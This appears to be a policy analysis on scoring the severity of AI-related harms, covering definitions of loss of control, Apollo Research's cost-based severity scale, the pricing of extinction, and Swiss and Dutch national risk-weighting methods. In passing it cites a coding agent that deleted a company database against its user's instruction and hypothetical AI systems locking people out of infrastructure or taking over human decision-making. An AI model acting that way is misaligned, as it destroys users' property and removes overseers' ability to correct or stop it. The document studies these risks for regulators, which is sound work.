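Official definitions disagree about how bad a loss of control has to be to count. The EU code of practice applies the term when people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Because of the "or", a model that anyone can switch off still qualifies if it doesn't reliably follow instructions. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review by experts, described loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes both definitions.

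The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has a slightly wider test, under which regaining control must be "extremely costly or impossible". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps the older wording. If an AI system locked administrators out of hospitals and ports until they removed it, slowly and at enormous expense, that would clearly meet the wider test. Whether it would meet the 2025 test is debatable, because the administrators still had a path to regaining control.

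Stix and colleagues point out that a literal reading of the EU definition covers a coding agent that deleted a company's database after its user had told it to change nothing. They doubt that the code's drafters intended this, because the code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, meaning one with significant effects on the EU market. A tolerance limit would have to specify which definition it uses, because a cap of one in a million per year would rule out every current model under the literal EU wording but could be sensible under the international report's definition.

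### The Apollo Research scale

To find out what researchers mean by loss of control, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works on advanced AI. They found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions, and 12 of these described the outcome concretely enough to estimate its cost. They rated each of the 12 for severity (how many people it affects, and how badly) and for persistence (how hard it is to stop the AI system and the harmful process it began). Both ratings run from 0 to 100 and use economic cost as a proxy:

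score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(550 trillion)

A cost of $1 scores 0, a cost of $550 trillion scores 100, and each tenfold increase adds about 6.8 points. The table lists the scores for six of their cost estimates.

| Scenario | Basis of the estimate | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI steals money to bribe people | "Billions" in the original text | $3 billion | 64 |
| Email assistant makes Americans anxious | Medical bills for 2.74 million extra cases | $6.3 billion | 66 |
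| Three months of blackouts in the EU and US | Value of lost load | $2.3 trillion | 84 |
| AI locks people out of US infrastructure | Damage from two hurricanes, scaled up | $13.3 trillion | 89 |
| Pandemic kills 2 to 2.8 billion people | $50,000 per death | $120 trillion | 96 |
| Human extinction | Average of two estimates | $543.5 trillion | 100 |

The scale has three degrees. Deviations are the mildest, with an upper limit at the $1.4 billion threshold mentioned earlier, or 62 points. Bounded loss of control does great damage that people can eventually contain, though this may require great sacrifices. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. Eight of the 12 scenarios are bounded and four are strict. Because none are deviations, Stix and colleagues infer that the term "loss of control" applies only to larger events. This is weak evidence, since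 people who write about AI catastrophes have little reason to describe small events.

Stix and colleagues gave each scenario the same score for persistence as for severity because they couldn't estimate the cost of persistence separately. All 12 scenarios therefore lie on the diagonal of their graph, and the second axis adds no information. They reason that harm that is harder to stop usually costs more. That is a fair generalisation, but a second axis is meant to show the exceptions. For example, the email assistant does mild harm for years before anyone notices the pattern, while an AI system that released a pathogen could kill millions even if it was then easy to switch off.

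Stix and colleagues grouped the scenarios by outcome, which avoids double counting but leaves out loss of control itself. A pandemic does the same harm whether terrorists or an uncontrolled AI system released the pathogen, but the AI system might go on to release another. A separate estimate of persistence would have captured that difference.

Because the scale is logarithmic, averaging the scores also understates the expected loss. An even chance of a $1.4 billion loss or a $550 trillion loss has an average score of 81, which corresponds to about $0.9 trillion. The expected loss is $275 trillion, roughly 300 times as much.

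### The price of extinction

The cost at the top of the scale is the average of two figures. One is the world's total wealth, $487 trillion, which doesn't include the value of people's lives. The other is $600 trillion, which the American judge Richard Posner calculated in *Catastrophe* (2004) using a value of $50,000 per life. At $50,000 per life, $600 trillion corresponds to 12 billion lives, 50% more than the 8 billion people now alive.

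The current official US value of a statistical life is $14.2 million, 284 times Posner's. At that value, the deaths of 8 billion people would cost about $114,000 trillion, or roughly a thousand years of world output, and would score 116 on a scale meant to end at 100. A pandemic that killed 38 million people, about half a percent of humanity, would cost $543.5 trillion, the level meant for extinction.

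The value of a statistical life holds only for small changes in risk, so pricing a small chance of extinction is more defensible than pricing extinction itself. A yearly extinction risk of one in a million adds one in a million to each person's yearly risk of death. That added risk is worth $14.20 per person at the American value, or $114 billion worldwide. At Posner's value it is worth 5 cents per person, or $400 million worldwide. A regulator who tolerates $100 million of expected harm a year would accept a yearly extinction risk of one in 4 million at Posner's value, but about one in 1.1 billion at the American one.

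Economists can also avoid a price per death altogether. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, imagine a planner who acts for everyone, and ask what share of consumption the planner would give up every year to remove an extinction risk. If welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption, the answer is:

share = 1 − e^(−ρ × (W_safe − W_risky))

Here ρ is the discount rate, W_safe is total future welfare if AI brings fast growth without danger, and W_risky is that total with the danger included. In one example, ρ is 3 percent and AI raises growth to 30 percent a year. Multiplying W_safe by ρ gives about 20.8, of which 10.8 comes from initial consumption and 10 from growth. A 10 percent chance of immediate extinction removes a tenth of this, or 2.08. To avoid this risk, the planner would give up 1 − e^(−2.08), or 87.5 percent, of consumption every year forever.

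The same model gives a tolerance criterion, because the planner can compare risky fast growth with safe slow growth. The result depends heavily on θ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At a θ of 1, the logarithmic case, the planner would accept up to a 45 percent chance of immediate extinction in exchange for 30 percent growth. At 1.5, the value in Growiec and Prettner's baseline, the limit is 0.28 percent, and at 2 it is about 0.001 percent. When θ is above 1, welfare has a ceiling, and people already near it gain little from more wealth.

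The results depend almost as much on a less visible assumption about how far above subsistence people are now, because the model sets welfare at zero for both extinction and life at bare subsistence. Growiec and Prettner's results fit a starting consumption of about 47,000 times subsistence, which would make sense if people spent $47,000 a year and could survive on $1. If consumption starts at 100 times subsistence instead, the planner gives up 77 percent of it rather than 87.5 percent, and the tolerable risk at a θ of 1.5 rises from 0.28 percent to about 6 percent.

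The economist Charles Jones compared growth with extinction risk in a similar model in 2024, and also found that the answer depends on whether welfare has a ceiling. In another version of the model, Jones included the possibility that AI might cure diseases, which makes a larger extinction risk acceptable. The planner in that version weighs lives lost against lives saved, so the result depends less on the exchange rate between lives and consumption.

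In 2025 Jones used the value of a statistical life to estimate how much to spend on reducing the risk. If a statistical life is worth $14.2 million, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $142,000 per person, which is more than a year of American income per head. Jones concluded that spending 5 percent of national income a year for two decades could be justified, depending on how much risk the money removed. Accounting for how much risk is removed is an advantage over Growiec and Prettner's 87.5 percent, which is the price of removing the risk completely, whether or not anyone can do so.

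### Can expected harm be infinite?

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that for some catastrophes this kind of calculation has no finite answer. His argument, known as the dismal theorem, concerned climate change. It assumes that an extra unit of consumption becomes more valuable without limit as consumption approaches zero, and that the probability of extreme losses falls slowly as the losses grow, which statisticians call a fat tail. Weitzman thought fat tails were hard to avoid because people have too little data to know how bad the extremes could be.

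In a simplified example where θ is 2, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone whose consumption has fallen to a tenth of its previous level.

| Consumption falls to | Value of an extra dollar | Chance, fat tail | Product | Chance, thin tail | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 1/100 | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 1 in 1 million | 0.01 |
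| 1/1,000 | 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.001 |

The products shrink with the thin tail and add up to about 0.11, but with the fat tail they grow at every step, so their sum has no limit. Society would then give up an unlimited amount today to guarantee one more dollar in the future.

The climate economist William Nordhaus objected that the theorem holds only under special conditions. It assumes that approaching zero consumption is infinitely bad, yet people accept small chances of extinction, for instance from asteroids, without spending everything they have to prevent them. Robert Pindyck showed that capping the value of an extra dollar makes the total finite, and that a thin tail can then justify as much spending as a fat one. John Horowitz and Andreas Lange pointed out that the theorem concerns only the first dollar. Once society has set aside a guaranteed reserve,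 consumption can't fall to zero, so the next dollar has a finite value.

These objections are persuasive against infinite spending, but they don't establish what finite value to use. Weitzman also accepted that the true value must be finite, and suggested capping the loss with something like a value of statistical life for civilisation. The result then depends largely on the cap, and the same unknown accounts for the gap between Posner's $600 trillion and $114,000 trillion.

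Treating extinction as infinitely severe would make a limit on expected harm useless. A 1 in 10 chance and a 1 in a trillion chance of an infinite loss both have infinite expected harm, so every system with any chance of causing extinction would exceed the limit, and comparing their expected harm wouldn't show which was more dangerous. A limit on the probability of extinction avoids this problem because it doesn't require a figure for how bad extinction would be.

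### The last 1 percent

At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greatest difference between peace and the war that kills 99 percent, but he believed the difference between the two wars was much greater. If 1 percent of people survived, they could rebuild, but killing everyone would end civilisation after only a few thousand years, even though the Earth may stay habitable for another billion.

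Parfit argued that killing the last 1 percent of people would be a greater loss than killing the first 99 percent. No measure that counts only the deaths of people alive today can produce that ranking. With 8 billion people alive, the first 99 percent is 7.92 billion deaths and the last 1 percent is 80 million. On Apollo's scale, at a fixed price per death, the last 1 percent adds 0.03 points.

To outweigh the deaths of the first 99 percent of people, the lost future would have to be as bad as another 7.84 billion deaths. If preventing a future life counts the same as a death, losing about 60 years of births at today's rate would be enough. On this view, extinction belongs in its own severity class, far above any disaster that leaves survivors.

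Parfit's comparison depends largely on whether the loss of future lives counts as a harm. Some philosophers hold that nobody is harmed by never being born, and on that view the death of the last 1 percent of people mainly adds 80 million deaths. Discounting future lives has a similar effect. The comparison also assumes that the survivors would recover and that the future would be good.

Public opinion doesn't clearly support giving extinction its own class. In 2019, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked 2,507 people in Britain and the United States to make Parfit's comparison. Most did not find extinction uniquely bad compared with a near-extinction that allows recovery, but more did when the researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences. The initial answers may therefore reflect what people were thinking about at the time more than a settled view about the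 future.

### Losing control without mass death

People could lose control of their future and still be healthy and rich. Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their study because it was too uncertain. But two of their four extinction scenarios come from works about permanent disempowerment in general, and Stix and colleagues costed both as extinction.

Growiec and Prettner group permanent human disempowerment with extinction as "doom" and assign a welfare of zero to outcomes with misaligned AI. Yet their best outcome also requires an irreversible AI takeover, after which people can no longer interfere with the main decisions. The loss of control doesn't lower welfare in that outcome because the AI shares human goals and consumption grows quickly. Their model measures welfare by consumption, so loss of control can't lower it by itself.

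The philosopher Adam Bales, whose work Chin and colleagues summarise, distinguishes three ways AI could disempower people. AI systems could exercise power over people (domination), reduce people's power to get what they want (incapacitation), or take over the main role in deciding humanity's future (disenfranchisement). Only incapacitation is sure to affect consumption or health, and disenfranchisement could last for centuries without reducing either.

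Whether that would be a harm is disputed. Sven Nyholm, another philosopher, argues that self-control is usually good but control over others often isn't. Most people also have little say over the institutions that govern them, and a benevolent AI system might govern better. The best reply is that societies can correct their mistakes while they keep control. Growiec and Prettner note that people's understanding of human needs has changed repeatedly. If there is a 1 percent chance each year of discovering a serious error in an AI system's goals, the chance of discovering one within a century is 63 percent, and people who can't change the system would have to live with the error.

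The closest available price for this loss comes from the surveys on free elections. One estimate put the value of free elections to Americans at about 100 percent of average income. Applying that percentage to world output of $111 trillion a year, forever, with a 3 percent discount rate gives $3,700 trillion. This is nearly seven times Apollo's figure for extinction, but 3 percent of the figure based on the American value of a statistical life. The respondents were imagining rule by humans rather than AI, and people have sometimes overthrown human rulers.

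### Scoring irreversibility separately

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) grades incidents by whether recovery is extremely costly or impossible, and assigns severity classes separately. This is better than combining the two in one number. Persistence, as Apollo defines it, would not be enough to grade recovery, because it covers only how hard the harm is to stop, not whether people can repair what they have lost.

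An assessor could instead multiply the harm per year by its expected duration, but the result would depend on the discount rate. Suppose a loss of control costs $1 trillion a year until people recover, and that the chance of recovery is the same each year.

| Average time to recovery | Total cost, no discounting | Total cost, 3 percent discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $0.5 trillion | $0.5 trillion |
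| 10 years | $10 trillion | $7.7 trillion |
| 100 years | $100 trillion | $25 trillion |
| Never | No limit | $33 trillion |

If future harm is discounted, a permanent loss of human control is only a third worse than one that lasts a century on average, but without discounting it outweighs everything else. Scoring reversibility separately means the severity figure doesn't depend on whether future harm is discounted.

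Irreversibility also matters because people may learn more about a risk before they act. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that avoiding an irreversible step has extra value when better information is expected. Suppose an AI system would bring benefits of $10 billion a year, worth $333 billion in total at a 3 percent discount rate, but has a 1 in 100 chance of causing an irreversible loss of $5 trillion, an expected loss of $50 billion. The benefits exceed the expected loss, but waiting is better if a year of testing would reveal whether the loss will happen, because waiting costs about $10 billion and avoids the $50 billion. If people could undo the loss cheaply, they would gain little by waiting.

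The hardest part is recognising an irreversible loss of control in time. Stix and colleagues warn that people may lose control gradually, so that nobody can say when it happened. The 2026 international report's section on loss of control does not cover "passive" cases, in which people come to rely on AI for important decisions. An assessor could track those cases before anything goes wrong by measuring how long an organisation would need to replace an AI system in a given role. If a hospital could return to manual scheduling within a day last year but would now need six months, control has become harder to regain, even though nobody has been hurt.

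## What happens when a government adds every kind of harm in one currency?

The Swiss government adds deaths, property damage, power cuts, ruined forests and lost public confidence into a single total in Swiss francs. Its Federal Office for Civil Protection (Bundesamt für Bevölkerungsschutz) first published this national risk analysis in 2013 and now updates it every five years. The latest report, *Bericht zur nationalen Risikoanalyse* (2026), covers 44 hazards, from hailstorms and pandemics to cyberattacks and war. It treats AI only as a trend that could change these hazards, but an assessor could use the same method for harm from an AI system.

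### From a scenario to a total

Under the Federal Office for Civil Protection's *National Risk Analysis Methodology* (2026), the office and outside specialists outline a significant, a major and an extreme version of each hazard. They describe only the major version in detail and estimate its damage. For a power outage, the major version is a complete loss of supply in several cantons for two to four days. The office uses the same intensity for every hazard so that it can compare them, though it acknowledges some leeway in deciding what counts as "major".

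Workshops of 6 to 25 experts then estimate the damage on 12 indicators. For nine of these, each expert first writes down an estimate alone. The group then discusses the estimates, starting with the lowest and highest, and settles on a consensus value, or on an average if it can't agree. The other three indicators (injuries, people who need assistance, and supply disruptions) have several components, so the group estimates them in open discussion. Experts can give an exact figure or choose one of eight damage classes, each about three times as severe as the one below. For the 2025 edition, three further workshops compared the ratings across hazards and could adjust each rating by at most one unit.

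Finally, the office multiplies each quantity by a price and adds the results.

| Harm | Unit | Price in francs |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | Person | 7.4 million |
| Injuries and illness | Weighted person | 500,000 |
| Need for assistance | Person-day | 250 |
| Damaged ecosystems | Square kilometre-year | 330,000 |
| Lost assets and response costs | Franc | 1 |
| Lost economic output | Franc | 1 |
| Supply disruptions | Weighted person-day | 500 |
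| Disrupted public order | Person-day | 500 |
| Territory, cultural heritage, reputation, public confidence | None | Value of the damage class |

The prices roughly represent what society would pay to avoid one unit of each harm, and the price of a death is a Swiss value of a statistical life.

Unlike the MIT table, the scale uses consistent exchange rates between harms. Class 1 ends at 10 deaths or CHF 50 million, and class 7 ends at 10,000 deaths or CHF 50 billion, so the rate is CHF 5 million per death at both ends. The boundaries for injuries, ecosystems and supply disruptions also match their prices. The one mismatch arose recently, when the office raised the price of a death from CHF 6.2 million to CHF 7.4 million. It left the class boundaries at CHF 5 million per death and added the other CHF 2.4 million directly to the total, so anyone who looks only at the classes will underestimate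 how much deaths contribute.

Consistent rates can still be questionable. On the Swiss scale, a life-threatening injury has a weight of 1, a serious injury that requires a hospital stay 0.1, and a minor injury 0.003. One death equals about 15 life-threatening injuries, 148 serious ones or 4,900 minor ones. Under the older British railway weights, a major injury equalled a tenth of a death, so an AI system that mostly caused broken bones would look far less harmful on the Swiss scale than on the British one.

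### Putting a value on public confidence

The office has no price for violated territory, damaged cultural heritage, a worse national reputation or lost confidence in government. Experts use written descriptions to assign each of these harms to a class, and the office adds the average value of lost assets in that class to the total. The descriptions for public confidence are roughly as follows.

| Class | Loss of public confidence | Value in francs |
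|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few days, over an issue of medium significance | 27 million |
| 2 | One to a few weeks, with isolated demonstrations | 87 million |
| 3 | One to a few weeks, over a significant issue | 270 million |
| 4 | Up to several weeks, with large demonstrations | 870 million |
| 5 | Several weeks, with isolated mass demonstrations and perhaps strikes | 2.7 billion |
| 6 | Several weeks of damage to general confidence, with nationwide mass demonstrations and long strikes | 8.7 billion |
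| 7 | Several months, with general strikes | 27 billion |
| 8 | Lasting or irreversible, with local groups running public life and even vigilantes | 87 billion |

The order is sensible, but the method turns this ordinal scale into a cardinal one by assigning it money values from a scale for property damage. Nobody asked the Swiss what they would pay to avoid several weeks of nationwide protest. Such protests are valued at CHF 8.7 billion because Class 6 is sixth on the list. If the list had ten classes or different descriptions, the same protests would have had another value.

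The descriptions also leave much to judgment, because none of the eight mentions a share of the population, even though the indicator is supposed to reflect how many people lose confidence. The descriptions rely on visible signs such as strikes, which can also reduce economic output and disrupt public order, so one strike may be counted three times in the total. In addition, 68 percent of the 265 experts involved in the 2025 edition came from the public sector, which is awkward for an indicator of confidence in government.

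### An AI-enabled power outage

Suppose attackers use an AI system to break into the controls of the Swiss grid, and 2 million people lose power for three days. Forty people die. The attack costs CHF 1 billion in assets and emergency response and CHF 2 billion in lost output. Experts put the loss of public confidence in class 5. Electricity has a weight of 0.1 among supply disruptions, so a day without it costs CHF 50 per person.

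| Harm | Calculation | Million francs |
|---|---|---|
| Lost electricity supply | 2 million people × 3 days × 0.1 × CHF 500 | 300 |
| Deaths | 40 × CHF 7.4 million | 296 |
| Assets and response | Direct estimate | 1,000 |
| Lost output | Direct estimate | 2,000 |
| Lost public confidence | Value of class 5 | 2,700 |
| **Total** | | **6,296** |

Lost confidence makes up 43 percent of the total, more than any other item. The next table changes one estimate at a time.

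| Change | Total in billion francs |
|---|---|
| None | 6.3 |
| Twice as many deaths | 6.6 |
| Twice the lost output | 8.3 |
| Confidence in class 4 | 4.5 |
| Confidence in class 6 | 12.3 |

Moving confidence up one class adds CHF 6 billion, which nearly doubles the total. That is as much as 811 more deaths would add, although only 40 people die in the event. The final comparison workshops could make exactly this one-class change. The experts would be deciding whether demonstrations would be isolated or nationwide and whether strikes would be long, which is hard to foresee for an attack that has never happened.

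An error of this size may be tolerable when comparing hazards. The office plots damage on a logarithmic scale, and its pandemic scenario causes CHF 100 billion to CHF 300 billion of damage, so the outage ranks far below the pandemic in either class. The error matters more when a regulator sets a limit. If the severity threshold S were CHF 10 billion, the outage would be under it in class 5 and over it in class 6, even though every measured quantity stayed the same.

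The least measured harm does not always dominate the total. The Bundesamt für Bevölkerungsschutz's *Stromausfall* (2026), a file on power outages, describes severe thunderstorms that leave about 2.5 million people without power for two days. It estimates 320 deaths, CHF 500 million in assets and response costs, and CHF 2.7 billion in lost output. At the official prices, these and the other priced harms that the file quantifies add up to about CHF 8.2 billion. The published total is between CHF 3 billion and CHF 10 billion, so it could include a class 4 loss of confidence but probably not a class 5 loss.

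A storm may do less political damage than an attack. The file rates the harm to Switzerland's reputation as low because a natural event damaged the grid. If an AI system caused the same outage, people might blame the company that built it or the government that allowed it, and experts could reasonably choose higher classes for reputation and confidence. Two outages with identical deaths and repair bills could then have very different totals. The difference in harm is real if the public does lose trust, but the total would depend on a guess about whom people will blame.

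### How much is a day without water worth?

Prices per unit can be as arbitrary as class values. The Federal Office for Civil Protection divides 20 goods and services into three groups: essential ones with a weight of 1, such as drinking water, food and emergency care; very important ones with a weight of 0.1, such as electricity and telecommunications; and important ones with a weight of 0.01, such as rail and air transport. A day without water therefore counts as much as ten days without electricity or 100 days without trains. The office says in a footnote that "there is no scientific basis for the weighting." It developed and adjusted the weights while using the method.

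If electricity had a weight of 1, the lost supply in the invented outage would cost CHF 3 billion instead of CHF 300 million, and the total would be CHF 9 billion. A decent argument for the lower weight is that much of the harm from an outage comes through other services, which the method counts separately. In the official scenario, 700,000 people lose their water and 900,000 can't get food for two days. Together these losses cost CHF 1.6 billion, whereas the missing electricity costs CHF 250 million. The invented example leaves out water, food and telephones, so its total is probably too low.

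The weights also influence the largest totals in the analysis. Armed conflict does more damage than any other hazard, and supply disruptions are its biggest component. In the pandemic scenario, deaths and supply disruptions, mainly of medical products, dominate. The office warns that its prices may have a crucial effect on total damage, and that the diagrams model risks rather than reality. It plans to review the prices periodically and consider a better way of showing uncertainty. For now, the main diagram shows each hazard as a single point.

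### The ceiling on political harm

A permanent collapse of public confidence in Switzerland, with vigilante groups replacing the state, counts as CHF 87 billion of harm, the same as about 11,800 deaths. In the pandemic scenario, a quarter of the country's 9 million people catch the disease and 0.4 percent of those infected die, which is about 9,000 deaths. On this scale, the collapse would be only about 30 percent worse than the deaths from the pandemic.

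Deaths have no such ceiling, because experts can enter an exact number. If an engineered virus killed 100,000 people, their deaths would cost CHF 740 billion. A lasting foreign occupation of a significant part of Switzerland would cost CHF 87 billion under the territory indicator, however large the occupied area. Even if territory, heritage, reputation and confidence all reached the top class, together they would add CHF 348 billion, as much as about 47,000 deaths.

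A ceiling is a serious flaw in a metric for AI harms, because the political outcomes that worry people most are permanent ones. It is harmless only where a country expects strikes and scandals but no collapse of the state. None of the 12 indicators measures people's power to decide their own future, so a permanent loss of human control that left everyone healthy and rich would register only through these four indicators, if at all.

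A subverted election would also have to count mainly as lost confidence. System A was worse than System B only if avoiding a subverted election was worth more than $150 billion. CHF 87 billion is below that at any recent exchange rate, so the scale would rank B as worse without anyone considering how bad the subversion was. If nobody discovered the subversion, confidence would not fall and the scale would record no harm. But false rumours of a stolen election could reach a high class even if the count was honest.

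### What the results are used for

The office multiplies each total by the event's yearly frequency to get an expected yearly loss. Pandemics rank first, at about CHF 8.8 billion, followed by long electricity shortages, a large influx of refugees, power outages and drought. A power outage happens roughly once in 30 years, which gives an expected loss of about CHF 260 million a year. A severe earthquake does at least ten times as much damage but happens about once in 1,200 years, so its expected loss is only CHF 130 million a year and it ranks eighth. A tolerance criterion with S at CHF 100 billion would apply to the earthquake but not the outage. The office gives very large events no extra weight and leaves readers to allow for society's aversion to them.

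This ranking would leave out an AI-enabled attack, because the office considers the probability of deliberate attacks too uncertain to estimate. Instead, it rates their plausibility from 1 to 5 by averaging scores for the attackers' intent and ability and for the feasibility of the attack. It rates the cyberattack scenario, a series of attacks on government and business over several months, as "somewhat plausible". Such ratings may help planners, but they don't provide the probability that a tolerance criterion needs. Because they are ordinal, the office also can't multiply them by a loss in francs to get an expected loss.

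Choosing one scenario per hazard creates a similar gap. The office deliberately leaves out small everyday events, even though their costs can add up. It also leaves out extreme events, because they could distort priorities without helping anyone prepare. For AI, this would exclude both mass fraud and human extinction.

The analysis sets no limits on risk. According to the Federal Office for Civil Protection's public overview, *National risk analysis* (2026), its main purpose is to provide "risk-based priorities in planning" for organisations that manage disasters. Politicians decide whether a risk is tolerable or requires action. The office's brochure *What risks is Switzerland exposed to?* (2026) likewise calls the handling of specific risks "a political decision".

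Planners use the scenarios widely. In a 2025 survey, 24 cantons said they chose hazards for their own analyses from the national catalogue, and 20 based their scenarios on the national ones. The Swiss railways use the hazard files to check their contingency plans and to design exercises. Officials setting up a national disaster medicine network took casualty numbers and timeframes from selected scenarios to work out what hospitals would face. Regulators also use the method to review 27 sectors of critical infrastructure.

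For most of this work, the figures behind the total matter more than the total itself. A hospital planner needs to know that an outage might seriously injure or sicken 2,000 people, and a water company needs to know that 700,000 customers might have no supply for two days. The office publishes such estimates in each hazard file, along with the damage class for every indicator, so people can use them without accepting any of the prices.

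## Who sets the weights between harms, and how much do they change the result?

The Swiss prices are one way of weighting harms. Governments that prefer not to put a price on a death can instead score each harm from 0 to 1 and give each score a weight. They still decide how much of one harm equals a given amount of another, but that decision is harder to see than it is with prices.

### When is it legitimate to add scores?

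Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the standard account of this approach, multi-attribute value theory, in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). An assessor scores each kind of harm from 0 for the best level in the range considered to 1 for the worst, multiplies each score by a weight, and adds the results:

total severity = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

The weights add up to 1, so an event that reaches the worst level on every kind of harm has a total of 1.

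With three or more kinds of harm, adding weighted harms together is valid only if the trade-off between any two does not depend on the level of a third. Suppose people consider 1,000 deaths and a $10 billion loss equally bad while the state functions. If institutions collapse and unemployment benefits stop, a $10 billion loss leaves families hungry, and people now consider it worse than 1,000 deaths. No fixed weights for deaths and money can represent both judgments. An assessor can sometimes fix this by counting hunger as a separate harm.

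Using a weighted sum to calculate expected harm requires a stronger condition. Consider two gambles, each decided by a coin toss. In the first, a country suffers either a pandemic or a collapse of its institutions. In the second, it suffers both or neither. A weighted sum gives the two gambles the same expected severity. But someone who thinks the country could recover from either disaster alone, and not from both together, would much prefer the first gamble, so that person can't use a weighted sum to calculate expected harm.

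### Swing weights

A harm's weight is meaningful only for a specified range of that harm. Suppose a regulator considers events with up to 1,000 deaths, up to $2.5 billion in losses and at most one subverted national election. To find the weights, an interviewer asks an official to imagine all three harms at the top of their ranges and choose which one to remove first. The official chooses the election, which gets 100 points, then gives 80 points to removing the 1,000 deaths and 20 to removing the $2.5 billion loss. Dividing each score by the total of 200 gives swing weights of 0.5 for the election, 0.4 for deaths and 0.1 for financial losses.

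These answers imply that a subverted election is as bad as 1,250 deaths, and that a death is as bad as a $10 million loss. If the score rises in proportion to deaths and to dollars lost, an event with 500 deaths and a $1 billion loss scores 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.24.

If the regulator extends the range to 10,000 deaths, removing all of them is worth 800 points to the same official. The weight of deaths then rises to 0.87 and that of the election falls to 0.11, even though the official's opinion of democracy hasn't changed. If the regulator kept the old weights by mistake, an election would count as much as 12,500 deaths, and a death would count as only $1 million.

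People setting weights should be asked how bad it would be to go from fair elections to one subverted election, compared with going from no deaths to 1,000. If they are asked "How important is democracy?" instead, one person may answer with a delayed local vote in mind and another with a permanent dictatorship.

### The Dutch national risk assessment

The Dutch government began using a weighted sum to compare national threats in the late 2000s. *Working with scenarios, risk assessment and capabilities* (Van der Horst, Pruyt and colleagues, 2012) describes ten criteria: loss of territory, damage to the country's international position, deaths, serious injuries and chronic illness, lack of basic necessities, costs, environmental damage, disruption of everyday life, violation of the democratic system, and social unrest. Experts rate each scenario on every criterion from A (limited) to E (catastrophic).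 These ratings count as 1, 3, 9, 27 and 81, and the standard calculation gives all ten criteria equal weight.

Equal weights imply that class E is equally bad on every criterion. Pruyt (2008), an earlier guide to the method, gives the definitions needed to test this. For costs, class E starts at €50 billion. For democracy, the class depends on how many of six things an event damages and for how long. The six include political representation, civil rights, public order and the financial system. Damage to three of them for a few months is class E, and so is a permanent dictatorship, because there is no higher class. With equal weights, both count the same as a loss of just over €50 billion. A banking collapse can also be counted twice, under both costs and democracy.

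Pruyt's guide tested four other sets of weights, each meant to represent an outlook found in Dutch society. The table shows the percentage weights for four of the ten criteria.

| Weight set | Deaths | Costs | Environment | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Individualist | 14 | 19 | 2 | 8 |
| Egalitarian | 12 | 4 | 13 | 13 |
| Fatalist | 13 | 10 | 4 | 11 |
| Hierarchist | 13 | 4 | 13 | 10 |

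The weights for deaths are nearly the same across the sets, but those for money and nature differ widely. A class E violation of democracy counts 3.25 times as much as a class E loss of money in the egalitarian set, but 0.42 times as much in the individualist set.

According to the guide, its designers derived the four sets intuitively, drawing loosely on a sociological theory, climate scenarios and a market-research model. The descriptions start from general attitudes, such as egalitarians supposedly seeing the economy as only a means to an end. That indicates how important the economy is to egalitarians in general, but not how they would compare a €50 billion loss with months of damage to political institutions. *The validity of the preference profiles used for evaluating impacts* (Willis, Potoglou and colleagues, 2012) examined whether the sets were valid and how to obtain weights that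 represent the Dutch population. Van der Horst and colleagues report that research for the justice ministry's research centre could not confirm the sets' validity, but they kept all four to test how robust the results are.

### How far can the ranking move?

Three hypothetical events show how much the Dutch choices matter. A ransomware attack shuts factories and scores E for costs and C for both everyday life and unrest. A subverted election scores E for democracy and C for unrest. A sabotage campaign scores C on eight criteria, all except territory and the environment.

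| Calculation | Factory shutdown | Subverted election | Sabotage | Worst event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 9.9 | 9.0 | 7.2 | Shutdown |
| Individualist | 17.6 | 7.2 | 8.3 | Shutdown |
| Egalitarian | 5.0 | 11.5 | 7.4 | Election |
| Fatalist | 10.1 | 9.9 | 7.7 | Shutdown |
| Hierarchist | 5.2 | 9.0 | 7.0 | Election |
| Equal weights, classes count 1 to 5 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 2.4 | Sabotage |
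| Equal weights, classes count 1 to 10,000 | 1,020 | 1,010 | 80 | Shutdown |

The last two rows use conversions from classes to numbers that van der Horst and colleagues also prescribe as standard tests. One adds the same amount for each class, which favours events that do moderate harm on many criteria. The other counts each class as ten times the class below, so a single E outweighs almost everything else. With the same expert ratings and weights, sabotage ranks first under the equal-step conversion but scores less than a tenth as much as the other events under the tenfold one. The choice of conversion therefore deserves at least as much scrutiny as the weights.

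A limit would be just as sensitive to the weights. If the severity threshold S were a total of 8 on the standard conversion, the factory shutdown would exceed it with equal weights but fall well below it with egalitarian weights.

Pruyt's guide warns that a single ranking would give false certainty. It also has analysts vary all the weights at random and check the weighted sum against two methods that rely less on numerical scores. If the order stays the same in all these checks, using it doesn't require agreement on the weights. If the order changes, the analysts at least know which disagreement caused it.

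### Splitting a category

When all criteria have equal weight, a subject's total weight depends on how many criteria the designers write for it. The ten Dutch criteria belong to five national interests, of which physical safety has three criteria and economic security has one. Another standard test gives the five interests equal weight, which raises the weight of costs from 10 to 20 percent and lowers the weight of deaths from 10 to 6.7 percent. In the example above, the factory shutdown would then score 17.4 and the subverted election 6.0.

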